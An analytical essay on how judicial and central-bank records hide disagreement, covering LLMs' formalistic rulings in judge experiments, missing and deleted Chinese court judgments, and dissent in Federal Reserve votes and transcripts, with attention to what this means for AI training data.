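Eight of the runs used models that could read every document in full. Three of those runs showed a sympathy effect in the same direction as the judges', and one showed the opposite effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o showed no such effect because the summaries had removed the subtle cues about the defendant. That seems wrong, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

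### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

A war-crimes appeal is unusual work for a US judge. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident instead. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

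For each court, half of the versions placed the accident in Kansas and half in Nebraska, and the driver and passenger were always both from the other state. A court in Wyoming had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the shared home state. They also varied which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did.

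In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the case 200 times with GPT-5. The model chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

| Court and what the law required | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming rule, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
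| South Dakota standard, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The 52% depends heavily on South Dakota, where most of the judges hypothetically sat. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, so some of those 26 departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion. In Wyoming, where the law was clear, ten of thirteen judges followed it.

The South Dakota judges chose the law without a cap in 17 of the 23 cases where the standard called for a cap, and in 16 of the 25 where it didn't. This looks like reluctance to leave a badly injured woman undercompensated, although Posner and Saran rightly say the sample is too small to be sure. None of those 17 judges mentioned the cap. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap invoked a public policy exception. Judges may need to state their objection to get around a firm rule but not a loose standard, though two judges are weak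 evidence for this.

The written reasons did reveal a common mistake. Fourteen of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer looked at where the parties lived when the case came to court, not when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. It also mentioned the missing cap in seven of them, so its reasons disclosed more on this point than the judges' did.

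The other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90%, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 79%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 chose the shared home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

### Do written opinions make models formalistic?

Posner and Saran suspect that language models absorb from opinions and textbooks an "official story" that judges only apply the law. If judges don't write down their other reasons, a model can't learn them from the opinions. The law students fit this explanation because they too had read many opinions and had little or no experience deciding cases. GPT-4o's portrayal of a realist as someone who finds policy arguments for the existing rule also fits.

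An opinion contains facts and an outcome as well as reasons, so if remorseful defendants won more often, a model could learn that pattern even if no judge admitted it. Posner and Saran recognise that further training might teach a model such statistical associations, but they treat this as a reason not to try it. For a developer who wants to predict rulings, the association would be enough. The model would miss the pattern only if the court also left remorse out of its account of the facts, as it may well do when it considers a detail irrelevant. The omission that matters most for prediction could therefore be in the facts rather than the reasons.

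Training text alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and were presumably both trained on many judicial opinions, yet GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time and GPT-5 always did. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is a plausible cause. Posner and Saran suggest that developers may have built in respect for the rule of law. When Posner and Saran asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it lectured them before complying with disclaimers. Training models to reason may add to this, because the reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested mostly assumed that everyone applies guidelines the same way. Competence may matter too, because a model can't follow the law if it gets the date of the shared home wrong.

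Prompt design is another possible explanation. The standard prompts cast the model as a judge and gave it legal materials, which encourages a legal answer. GPT-4o behaved differently when cast as a legal scholar, so the role can matter. But telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and that the parties' characteristics had been chosen deliberately changed nothing.

Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment on an open model. They would write thousands of artificial cases in which remorse raises a defendant's chance of winning by a known amount. They would train one copy of the model on opinions that state this influence, a second on opinions with the same facts and outcomes but purely legal reasons, and a third on the second set with the remorse removed from the facts. Every copy would then go through the same post-training. Before and after it, the researchers would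 test each copy on new cases, asking it in some tests to decide the case and in others to predict the outcome.

If written reasons cause the formalism, the second copy should respond to remorse less than the first even before post-training. If the second copy matches the first and only the third ignores remorse, the facts section is the cause. If an effect disappears after post-training, that would point to the developers' choices. If it appears only in forecasts, that would point to the prompt.

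### A poor imitator and a good follower

GPT-5 would have been little help in predicting a judge's decision in the accident case. It always gave the legally correct answer, so it would have matched a randomly chosen judge 52% of the time. In the war-crimes appeal, too, a model's consistency did not mean that judges would agree with it. When the precedent supported Horvat's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did.

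The same models look impressive at following the law. When a law sets one measurable goal, ignoring everything else is an advantage. Posner and Saran cite a study of New York bail decisions, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges and could have cut jailing by 41.9% without more crime, partly because many judges were considering factors the statute excluded.

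Posner and Saran nevertheless conclude that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it ruled like the students and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at applying one precedent in a timed exercise and still be worse at most of a judge's job.

The cap on damages provides a better argument for the judges. They took part in the study in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. Judges who resisted the cap arguably anticipated that ruling, while a model that always applied it would have enforced a limit the court soon rejected. But a judge who avoids a cap without saying so gives the losing side no chance to challenge the real reason for the decision.

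A model that imitated judges perfectly would share their defect of deciding partly on unstated grounds and then writing purely legal reasons. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept such a model as a judge.

### Model output as evidence of what the law means

Some judges have begun asking language models what words in legal texts mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, and later of "physically restrained" in the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. He proposed using such answers as one source among several, not to decide the case.

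Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that language models' answers are unreliable and nobody has shown they measure legal meaning. Their main example is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed twice, years apart, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. An earlier study had found that one OpenAI model favoured "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. A later version favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1, and a small change in the wording of the answer reversed that preference. When the researchers offered the dates as options A and B, GPT-3.5 chose A about 91% of the time, whichever date it stood for.

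These models are old, and GPT-5's 200 correct rulings suggest that instability is a smaller problem now, at least in a case with clear instructions. The second objection doesn't depend on instability, since GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent in the accident case but wrong in half of it.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that even a stable and representative answer from a model would not settle what a law means. Someone has to choose which context counts, and a standard prompt would only move that choice from judges to whoever writes the prompt and builds the model. They also argue that one test of GPT was circular, because the researchers who asked it whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" adjusted the prompt until its answers resembled an existing survey. Even if a model predicted public opinion perfectly, a judge who adopted its answer would be deferring to a poll instead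 of deciding the case. Pruss and Allen would allow model output as flawed evidence about a word, much like a dictionary, but never as the answer to whether someone broke the rule.

Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a persuasive opinion used to be reasonable evidence that its author had worked through the law, but language models can produce the text without doing that work. This is a good reason not to trust a model's ruling just because it reads well. Spamann and Klöhn's results suggest that this evidence was already weak for human judges, whose opinions read like applications of precedent even though the precedent had no detectable effect on their rulings. Human judges do face checks that don't rely on the text, such as having to step aside when they have a personal stake in a case. But these rules cover known conflicts of interest and would not have caught a judge who simply liked Horvat.

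## Chinese court judgments: unpublished disagreement and missing cases

Researchers who gave judges the war-crimes appeal had to infer what influenced the judges' decisions. Chinese courts record many such influences, including who disagreed, but in files that the public can't read. Many judgments are also missing from the public archive that AI developers use, so a model's training data may omit the disagreement in a case or the entire case.

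### Where a minority opinion goes

A single judge decides many Chinese cases. A collegial panel, usually of three members, hears the rest, including all significant cases. When the members disagree, the majority decides. The older text of the law in China Daily's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) requires the panel to enter the minority's opinions in the record of its deliberations, which every member signs. Rules for collegial panels from the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, repeat the requirement to record minority opinions, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Sets Rules for Collegial Panel Operation* (2022).

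Chinese courts keep two files on each case, as China Justice Observer's *Case Files Show Another Side of Chinese Litigation* (2019) explains. The main file holds the complaint, the evidence, the trial transcript and the judgment, and the parties can read it. The supplementary file holds the record of the panel's deliberations, the responsible judge's internal report and any instructions from superiors or a higher court. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court told courts to let parties view the non-confidential parts of the supplementary file online, but those parts presumably don't include the deliberations.

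A developer who wanted soft labels would therefore need the supplementary files, and even these may understate disagreement. *Black Hole of Responsibility* (Xin He, 2012) reports that one judge is responsible for each case and that the other panel members are largely symbolic. Those members have little reason to dissent from the responsible judge if they have barely studied the case.

### When the panel's vote does not decide

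Panels refer some cases to the court's adjudication committee, a group of senior officials who decide without hearing the parties. Shao Liuyi, a legal scholar, read one intermediate court's committee minutes on 770 cases from 2011 to 2015. China Justice Observer's *How Does the Chinese Court's Adjudication Committee Participate in Case Trial?* (2019) reports the results. The table shows the 613 cases where the committee settled on an outcome.

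| The panel's view | The committee's decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Agreed with the panel | 367 |
| Split | Agreed with the majority | 135 |
| Split | Agreed with the minority | 83 |
| Unanimous | Rejected the panel's view | 28 |

In 111 of these cases, or 18%, the panel had to issue a judgment that most or all of its members had opposed. If a developer made soft labels from the panels' votes, those 111 labels would favor a different outcome from the one in the judgment. The panels were split in at least 36% of the cases, but that rate can't be applied to ordinary cases, because this court sent only 3% to 6% of its cases to the committee in the years for which figures are available.

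Xin He read the 2009 minutes of a lower court in Shaanxi province where the committee handled far more. It reviewed almost every criminal case, for about 20 minutes each, and changed nearly 41% of the outcomes the judges proposed. Many changes were small. In 51 cases it altered only supplementary penalties, and it always raised the fine. The committee rarely took a formal vote, nobody signed the minutes, and the court president had the final word when members could not agree. Nobody could calculate a vote share from such minutes, even with full access.

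Court leaders also review judges' decisions outside the committee. They reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, while the courts concluded 36.2 million, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The report does not give the number of outcomes the leaders changed. 樊 (2025) argues in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* that this supervision ties each judge's decision to court policy, performance targets and the aim of consistent rulings. The views of people outside the panel can therefore matter as much as disagreement within it.

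An adjudication committee's reasons may not appear in the judgment. In one of Shao's cases, taxi drivers and a taxi company disputed who owned the cars and who held the right to operate them. The committee feared that a clear win for either side would cause trouble with the other, so it gave the cars to the drivers and the operating right to the company. The published judgment justified the drivers' ownership by the principle that whoever pays for something owns it, and the company's operating right by the public's need for good transport. *基层法院审判委员会压力案件决策的实证研究* (王 and 刘, 2017) describes the same practice in nearly 600 committee records from a county court, where the committee responded to political and social pressure with rulings that all sides could accept.

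A model trained on the taxi judgment might learn the outcome and the legal principle, but not that the committee was choosing a compromise. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court told courts to disclose the committee's decision and reasons in their judgments. Where courts comply, readers will at least know that the panel did not decide alone.

### Courts that print dissents and courts that don't

A few Chinese courts have experimented with printing the minority's view in their judgments, among them the Guangzhou Maritime Court and intermediate courts in Shanghai and Beijing. 蔡 (2018), a prosecutor, argues for reviving the idea in *判决书中公开不同意见议题之重拾* and answers two main objections. One is that judges who fear public pressure would hide their dissent by voting with the majority. 蔡 replies that making judges sign a judgment they reject does more harm to their independence. The other is that a visible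 split weakens the court's authority. 蔡 replies that a law binds everyone even if some legislators voted against it.

The first objection matters more for training data because publishing dissents could change how judges vote. The published votes might then contain less disagreement than the secret ones do now.

蔡 would start with civil and commercial cases in intermediate courts and publish only disagreements about law, because a losing company once used a panel's split as grounds for years of petitions. The published judgments would then give a model no examples of judges disagreeing about facts. In Shao's court, 324 cases went to the committee because of doubts about the facts, compared with 72 because of doubts about how to apply the law.

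The Court of Justice of the European Union also keeps its deliberations secret and decides by majority, but its judgments contain neither dissents nor vote counts, unlike those in Strasbourg. They name the judges who took part and give a single set of reasons. In many cases an advocate general, a member of the court who does not vote, first publishes an independent opinion. A developer could treat a conflict between this opinion and the judgment as a rough sign that the question was difficult. Such a conflict would be a poor substitute for a vote count, because an advocate general can disagree with a unanimous court or agree with a narrow majority.

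### China Judgments Online

The Supreme People's Court opened China Judgments Online, a national website for judgments, in 2013 and since January 2014 has required courts to post most of their final decisions there. *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) reports that the site had received more than 166 million judgments by July 2026.

The rules exclude cases involving state secrets, divorce and family cases, and civil cases that end in mediation. They also let courts withhold any other case that is "not suitable for publication". A court that withholds a case is supposed to post the case number and the reason. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) found only one provincial high court, Jilin's, that did this consistently.

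Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, in *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions*, had already identified the problem of missing data in a study of 1,058,986 documents from Henan province. To measure it nationally, researchers needed each court's total caseload, which courts do not publish systematically. They estimated it from case numbers, which each division of a court assigns in order. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same method to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks:

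estimated total = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

Here m is the highest case number seen and k is how many numbers were seen. China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* gives an example in which the public can find cases numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. With m = 11 and k = 7, the estimate is 11.6, or about 12 cases, of which the court has published seven.

Wu and Yang estimate that 3,638 courts published roughly 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases (mostly disputes between citizens and government agencies) and 40% of civil cases between 2013 and 2018. Courts in many coastal provinces published more than those in the west. When Wu and Yang checked their method against 110 known caseloads, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for the others, so the estimates are accurate enough to show large gaps. However, they overstate how many cases a developer can use, because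 they count a case as available even when the site gives only partial information about it.

Publication then fell sharply. Liebman and colleagues counted the cases available in October 2023 by the year of the decision:

| Type of case | Decided in 2019 | Decided in 2021 | Decided in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 1,484,669 | 634,977 | 177,350 |
| Civil | 14,403,929 | 9,642,778 | 4,939,104 |
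| Administrative | 556,353 | 101,521 | 854 |

Courts also took down older judgments. Between August 2020 and July 2021, the number of available criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 fell by 633,153, or 9%. For some offences, almost all the judgments disappeared. The researchers had saved 23,044 judgments from 2015 for "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a charge that the authorities sometimes use against peaceful critics, and 4,152 for extortion. By July 2021 the site had none of either. Most of the deleted cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues call it "sensitivity contagion" when officials remove a whole category of cases because a few are sensitive.

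ChinaFile cites a report that a much larger number of cases, at least 11 million, were removed in early 2021, though some may have been restored. The number of available cases from 2013 to 2018 was only about 530,000 lower in July 2021 than in August 2020, so most of the 11 million had probably been restored by then or were from later years.

Publication has partly recovered since 2024. The Supreme People's Court reports that courts posted 10.98 million documents in 2025, up 13.3%. That equals 30% of the cases they concluded, though the rules never required courts to post every case. In late 2023 the court announced two more databases: one of judgments, open only to court staff, and a public one that now has about 5,300 cases the court selected as models for judges. A developer who trained only on the public database would have clean, authoritative examples but almost no evidence of how often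 courts reach each outcome.

### Models built on the judgments

The best-known dataset from the website is CAIL2018, which Xiao, Zhong and colleagues released in 2018 for a competition to predict court judgments. It contains more than 2.6 million criminal cases. A model receives the facts as the judgment describes them and predicts the charge, the relevant articles of law and the length of the prison term. The developers found prison terms the hardest to predict.

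All these targets are hard labels, so a two-year sentence gets the same label whether or not one judge wanted three years. As in Strasbourg, the facts come from a document the court wrote after reaching its decision.

CAIL2018 is nevertheless now more complete than the website in one respect. Its creators collected the cases before the deletions of 2020 and 2021, so it should still include cases of offences that later disappeared from the website. A developer who collected the same kind of data in 2021 would have had almost no examples of them.

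Liebman and colleagues describe Chinese courts' growing use of AI to monitor and guide judges' decisions, which became possible once the courts had digitized their judgments. The Supreme People's Court launched a legal language model called Faxin in 2024. In its 2026 report, the court describes continuing work on an AI system to assist with trials and insists that the system is only an aid and that judges alone are responsible for decisions. The court does not describe that system's training data in the report, but it does state that an AI assistant for training judges draws on the national courts' case information.

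A court that trains a model on its internal database could avoid many of the public archive's gaps, and could in principle add the deliberations from the supplementary files. There is no public evidence that Chinese courts have done this. If they use only the judgments, even a complete set, the training data will still omit the panels' disagreements.

### How missing cases affect accuracy and confidence

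Selective publication can make a model look better than it is. Suppose courts decide 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 contested, and publish three quarters of the routine cases but only one quarter of the contested ones. If a model correctly predicts 95% of routine outcomes and 60% of contested ones, whether or not they are published, its accuracy is about 92% on the published cases but 88% on all cases. A drop of this kind on contested cases is realistic, since the model trained on Strasbourg judgments also did worse when the judges had split.

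| | All cases | Model correct | Published cases | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 760 | 600 | 570 |
| Contested | 200 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 650 | 600 (92%) |

The model appears to be 92% accurate, but its accuracy would be 88% on the courts' whole caseload and 80% on the 350 unpublished cases.

If the model can distinguish contested cases from routine ones by their facts, it can learn to give its answer a probability of 0.95 in routine cases and 0.60 in contested ones. Both figures are also correct for unpublished cases, so no individual prediction is overconfident, although the developer's estimate of overall accuracy is too high. If the model can't distinguish them, it will learn a probability of about 0.92 for every case, which is overconfident by 4 percentage points on the full caseload and by 32 on contested cases.

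A worse problem arises when publication depends on who won. Imagine 100 lawsuits against government agencies with facts so similar that no model could tell them apart. The agency wins 60 and loses 40. If the court publishes 75% of the agency's wins and 25% of its losses, the archive will contain 45 wins and 10 losses, and a model will learn that the agency wins 82% of the time. In general,

odds in the archive = true odds × (share of wins published ÷ share of losses published)

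The true odds of a win are 60 to 40, or 1.5, but courts publish wins at three times the rate of losses, so the odds in the archive are 4.5, or an 82% chance of winning. More data from the same archive would only reduce the uncertainty around the 82% estimate. Temperature scaling would not help either, because the developer would fit the temperature to cases from the same archive, where 82% is correct. The developer would have to divide the odds by three to correct the estimate, but can't get that figure from gaps in case numbers, which don't show who won the missing cases.

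If official statistics showed how often agencies lose, a developer could compare that rate with the rate in the archive. The Supreme People's Court reports that agencies' loss rate in one class of administrative cases fell by 0.7 percentage points in 2025, but it omits the rate itself.

Missing cases would not bias the model's confidence if courts withheld them at random, or if the courts' choice depended only on facts that the model is given and learns to use correctly. Leaving out half of all theft cases by lottery would give the model fewer training examples but would not push its probabilities up or down. If courts instead withheld every case of an offence, the model would have no examples from which to learn a probability for it.

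Chinese court judgments are missing from the public record because of several kinds of selection. Some were deleted because of the charge, which is visible in the text of a judgment. These deletions may still have made the remaining criminal cases more predictable on average, because a vague charge such as picking quarrels probably leaves judges more room to disagree than a drunk driving charge, which a blood test usually settles.

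Removals at a litigant's request are more worrying. Liebman and colleagues note that influential companies seem to get some judgments taken down, that firms offer removal for a fee, and that a court in Hubei removed one judgment because it was hurting a company's access to credit. A company has more reason to hide a case it lost than one it won, so a model trained on the remaining judgments would probably underestimate how often such companies lose.

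Settlements may have the opposite effect. Hinrich Foundation's *The case of the missing cases* notes that Chinese databases omit mediated and settled cases, and that a later settlement can make a published decision disappear. Parties often settle when both can foresee the result, so the disputes that reach judgment may be harder to predict than average. A model tested on them would then look less accurate than it would be on all disputes.

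Criminal cases can also end before a verdict. In 2025 Chinese courts acquitted 294 people and allowed prosecutors to withdraw charges against 1,235. If many of the withdrawn cases were heading for acquittal, verdicts alone greatly understate how often prosecutions fail. The courts concluded about 1.56 million criminal cases that year, so the effect on a model's average confidence in conviction would still be tiny, but it could be large for a defendant with a strong case.

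All these effects on confidence are inferred, because Liebman, Wu and their colleagues measured how many judgments are missing but not how the gaps change a model's predictions. 何 (2022) warns in *法学研究中裁判文书运用的方法论检讨*, a review of criminal-law research, that nobody knows the full set of judgments and that the published ones may not be representative. The same warning applies when the published judgments are used as training data.

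Researchers could measure part of the effect of missing cases using Liebman and colleagues' own copy of all 42 million cases that Chinese courts published between January 2014 and September 2018. They could train one model on that copy and another on the same cases minus those since deleted, then compare each model's confidence with the outcomes of cases set aside from the full copy. This would show the effect of the deletions, but not of judgments that courts never published.

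### Missing appeals in the United States

Judgments can go missing for reasons other than censorship. Merritt McAlister, a US law professor, found in *Missing Decisions* (2021) that many decisions of the federal courts of appeals are absent from Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases for US lawyers. The missing decisions are mostly "unpublished" ones, a label judges give to decisions they think add nothing to the law.

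If those appeals are mostly routine, the selection is the opposite of that in the first Chinese example. If a database contained one quarter of the 800 routine cases and three quarters of the 200 contested ones, the same model would score 80% on the database but 88% on all cases. If it could not tell the two kinds apart, it would be underconfident. Disagreement would also look more common than it is. Dissents were rare in the published appeals that Epstein, Landes and Posner sampled, and they were probably even rarer among all appeals.

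However, people without lawyers bring many routine appeals and usually lose. If the database omits a large share of those losses, the model could overestimate such appellants' chances of winning. This is also an inference, because McAlister studied the databases and not models trained on them.

In the US, researchers could test more easily than in China whether a model's confidence differs between decisions that commercial databases include and those they omit. According to the Hinrich Foundation, the US federal courts' PACER system publishes their dockets in full with few exceptions. A docket lists the filings and rulings in a case, so it shows that a decision exists even when the databases lack it. Researchers could draw a random sample of appeals from the dockets and compare the model's confidence on the two groups.

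## The Federal Reserve's rate committee: votes, statements, minutes and transcripts

The Chinese and US court archives are missing whole cases. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes a record of every regular meeting, so archival selection hardly affects its records. It publishes four records of each meeting, and the more detailed ones come out later. Researchers can compare them to see where disagreement is left out.

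The committee meets eight times a year. When every seat is filled, nineteen people take part: the governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. They receive the same staff forecast, discuss the economy, and then each state the policy they prefer. Twelve of them vote. The committee announces the vote in a short statement the same day. The minutes generally follow three weeks later, and the word-for-word transcript after five years.

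### One meeting in four records

The June 2026 meeting was Kevin Warsh's first as chair, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). The table compares the Federal Reserve's announcement that day (2026) with its later *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*.

| Record | Delay | Disagreement at the June 2026 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | None | 12–0 for leaving the rate unchanged |
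| Statement | None | No sign of any |
| Minutes | Three weeks | "A few" participants saw a case for a rise |
| Transcript | Five years | Not yet public |

The participants who saw a case for a rise still supported leaving the rate alone. The minutes also show a wide split about the rest of the year. "Many" participants thought the right rate for December was within or slightly below the current range, and "many other" participants thought it was above that range.

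A developer who built a soft label from this vote would get 1 for "no change", the same as the hard label. The minutes show that opinion was more divided than the vote suggests, but they don't supply a better number, because they use words such as "a few" and "several" instead of counts and don't give names. "Participants" covers everyone in the discussion, so the few may all have been among the seven without a vote. At the next meeting, three members who had voted for no change in June voted for a rise. They may have been the few, or they may have changed their minds. The transcript should settle this when it is released in 2031 or later.

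At the June meeting, a majority of participants saw advantages in shortening the committee's statement, and the new version has only three brief paragraphs.

### Counting disagreement in statements and transcripts

*Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2025) found that votes against the decision made up 6.93% of all votes from 1976 to 2018. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues, 2024) looked for disagreement in the wording of statements and transcripts from 1994 to 2016, rather than the votes. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to label each sentence in the statements and each speaker in the transcripts as hawkish (leaning towards higher rates to restrain inflation), dovish (leaning towards lower rates to support jobs and growth) or neutral.

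The study counts a document as containing dissent if it has at least one hawkish label and at least one dovish label. By this rule, 47% of statements and 82% of transcripts contained dissent. When the statement contained none, the transcript still did in more than 69% of cases, or about 37% of all meetings.

One of their examples comes from January 2016. Loretta Mester, a regional bank president, was reasonably confident that inflation would return to 2%. Daniel Tarullo, a governor, was not, and had become more doubtful since an earlier meeting. In its statement, the committee said only that it expected inflation to rise to 2% over the medium term.

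The rule is too crude to measure how much disagreement each record omits. It can count a statement as containing dissent even when no one disagreed. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve said that job gains had "remained low" and that inflation was "somewhat elevated". GPT-4 might well label one sentence dovish and the other hawkish, although every member could accept both. This may be why the paper reports dissent in 47% of statements yet concludes that the statements omit diverging opinions almost entirely.

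In the transcripts, the problem is the number of speakers. The researchers scored 5,691 of them, or about 31 per meeting at eight meetings a year, so the count probably includes staff. Suppose a meeting has no hawks but GPT-4 wrongly labels 2% of speakers as hawkish. With 31 speakers, the chance of at least one such mistake is 47%, and any real dove at the meeting would then complete the hawk-dove pair. Peskoff and colleagues note that GPT-4 mostly confuses neighbouring categories, but that is enough to create a false hawk, because the rule counts "mostly hawkish" as hawkish and the category next to it is "neutral".

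The rule also gives the same result for one hawk among eighteen doves as for an even split, and it misses disagreement between two hawks about how far to raise rates. Peskoff and colleagues are surely right that transcripts contain more disagreement than statements, but the difference between 47% and 82% doesn't show how much more. These figures also can't be compared directly with the 6.93%, which is a share of votes, not of meetings. Across Tsang and Yang's 370 meetings, that share amounts to about three dissents for every four meetings.

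### What a dissent costs

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras et al., 2026) measured disagreement more carefully. At least two research assistants read the transcript of each of 268 meetings held between 1966 and 1990, and the researchers then classified which interest rate each participant wanted and why. Voting members dissented only about 8% of the time, although participants in the same meeting were often divided among two, three or more policies.

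Even a large disagreement seldom produced a dissent. A member whose preferred rate change differed from the rest of the committee's by a percentage point was only about 6 percentage points more likely to vote against the decision. Adding this to the 8% average suggests that about six in seven such members still voted for it.

Who chaired the committee mattered more. Members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan, and almost 12 points more likely under William Miller, than under William McChesney Martin. A model trained on vote tallies could therefore treat the effect of a change of chair as a change in how much the members disagreed.

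Howes and colleagues suggest that members hold back because dissenting reduces their influence, which they estimated by how much the committee's decision moved with each person's preferred rate. When the chair preferred a rate one point higher, the decision was more than 0.8 points higher. For other governors, the difference was about half as large. Each dissent in the previous four meetings reduced a member's estimated influence by almost 20%, and having dissented at least once reduced it by about a third.

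The researchers interpret this loss as punishment by the chair, but they also offer another explanation. Members may dissent only when they see that the committee is moving away from them and they can't stop it, in which case their influence would have fallen anyway. The estimates fit both explanations, and the difference matters to anyone who uses the votes as labels. If chairs punish dissent, many members who vote yes are hiding an objection. If members dissent only when they have given up, a vote against reflects their hopes of winning as much as the strength of their disagreement.

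Some members withhold dissents for the sake of the institution. Tarullo told colleagues in 2016 that over the past several years he had abstained instead of dissenting because it was important "to project an ability to agree".

A lack of dissents can also mean that members agree. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond bank, sees the scarcity of dissents around 2021, together with increasingly similar public remarks, as strong evidence that the committee's views had become less diverse. The votes alone can't establish this, since dissents were also scarce in periods when the transcripts show a lot of disagreement. The public remarks are better evidence, but members who want to present a united front would also be careful in speeches. The 2021 transcripts will provide a better test when they are released after the five-year delay.

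### The dissents of 2026

Formal dissent rose sharply in 2026. The table shows four of the year's meetings, based on reports from the Federal Reserve for April and July and Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) for October.

| Meeting | Vote | Members voting against, and what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| April | 8–4 | Miran: a cut. Hammack, Kashkari and Logan: different wording |
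| June | 12–0 | None |
| July | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan: a rise |
| October | 10–2 | Cook and Hammack: a rise |

In these four meetings, 9 of 48 votes (19%) went against the decision, compared with 6.93% in 1976–2018. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) is the source for the names and reasons for October. The title presumably refers to dissents in the same direction, because Stephen Miran, a governor, had dissented alongside three regional presidents in April.

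The April vote shows how an accurate tally can mislead. The committee left the rate unchanged, and a soft label built from the vote would give that decision 0.67. But three of the dissenters, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, also wanted the rate unchanged. They objected to language hinting that the next move would be a cut. Eleven of the twelve members therefore supported the rate decision, so its label should be 0.92. The three objections belong to a separate question about the wording, on which Miran's view is unknown. To correct the label, a developer needs the reasons for each vote, which the statement gives, as well as the tally.

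*How the Fed Makes Decisions*, a December 2025 essay by Howes and colleagues, suggested that dissent might become more open as Jerome Powell's term as chair neared its end, because an outgoing chair has less power over members. The four dissents in April and the lack of any at Warsh's first meeting fit that idea, but it doesn't explain the three in July and two in October, under a new chair.

The dissenters of 2026 also don't seem to have lost much influence. In June the committee dropped the language that three of them had opposed in April. In July the same three wanted the rate a quarter of a point higher, and it reached that level by October. Rising concern about inflation may have persuaded the others, and a few months are little evidence against an estimate, based on 25 years of meetings, that dissenters lose influence. But those meetings ended in 1990, so the estimate may not apply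 to the current committee.

### Learning hidden dissent from votes

Transcripts are too long for researchers to read many of them each year, so Tsang and Yang trained a model to find hidden dissent in them. One of their examples is the May 1998 meeting, where Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, worried about inflation and proposed tighter policy. J. Alfred Broaddus, who had no vote that year, would have preferred "a small move today". Minehan still voted with the committee to leave the rate unchanged.

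The researchers built the model in several steps:

1. They collected the transcripts of 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018, removed the staff's remarks, and grouped together everything each voting member had said at a meeting. Paired with the member's vote, this gave 3,950 labelled records.
2. They deleted sentences without any economic terms and then dropped records with fewer than five sentences. Of the 3,523 records left, 244 had a vote against.
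3. An existing language model turned each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
4. They did the same for the chair's remarks at that meeting. The chair consistently votes with the majority, so these remarks stand in for the committee's position.
5. A neural network compared the member's words with the chair's and predicted the member's vote. Because votes against are rare, the researchers repeated them in training until the network saw as many of them as votes in favour.
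6. They used the network's probability of a vote against, from 0 to 1, as the member's hidden dissent score, and averaged the scores to get a figure for the meeting.

The network correctly predicted 84.2% of votes in records it was not trained on. This is a good result if those records contained equal numbers of votes for and against, but a poor one if they had the natural mix, in which always predicting "for" would be right 93% of the time.

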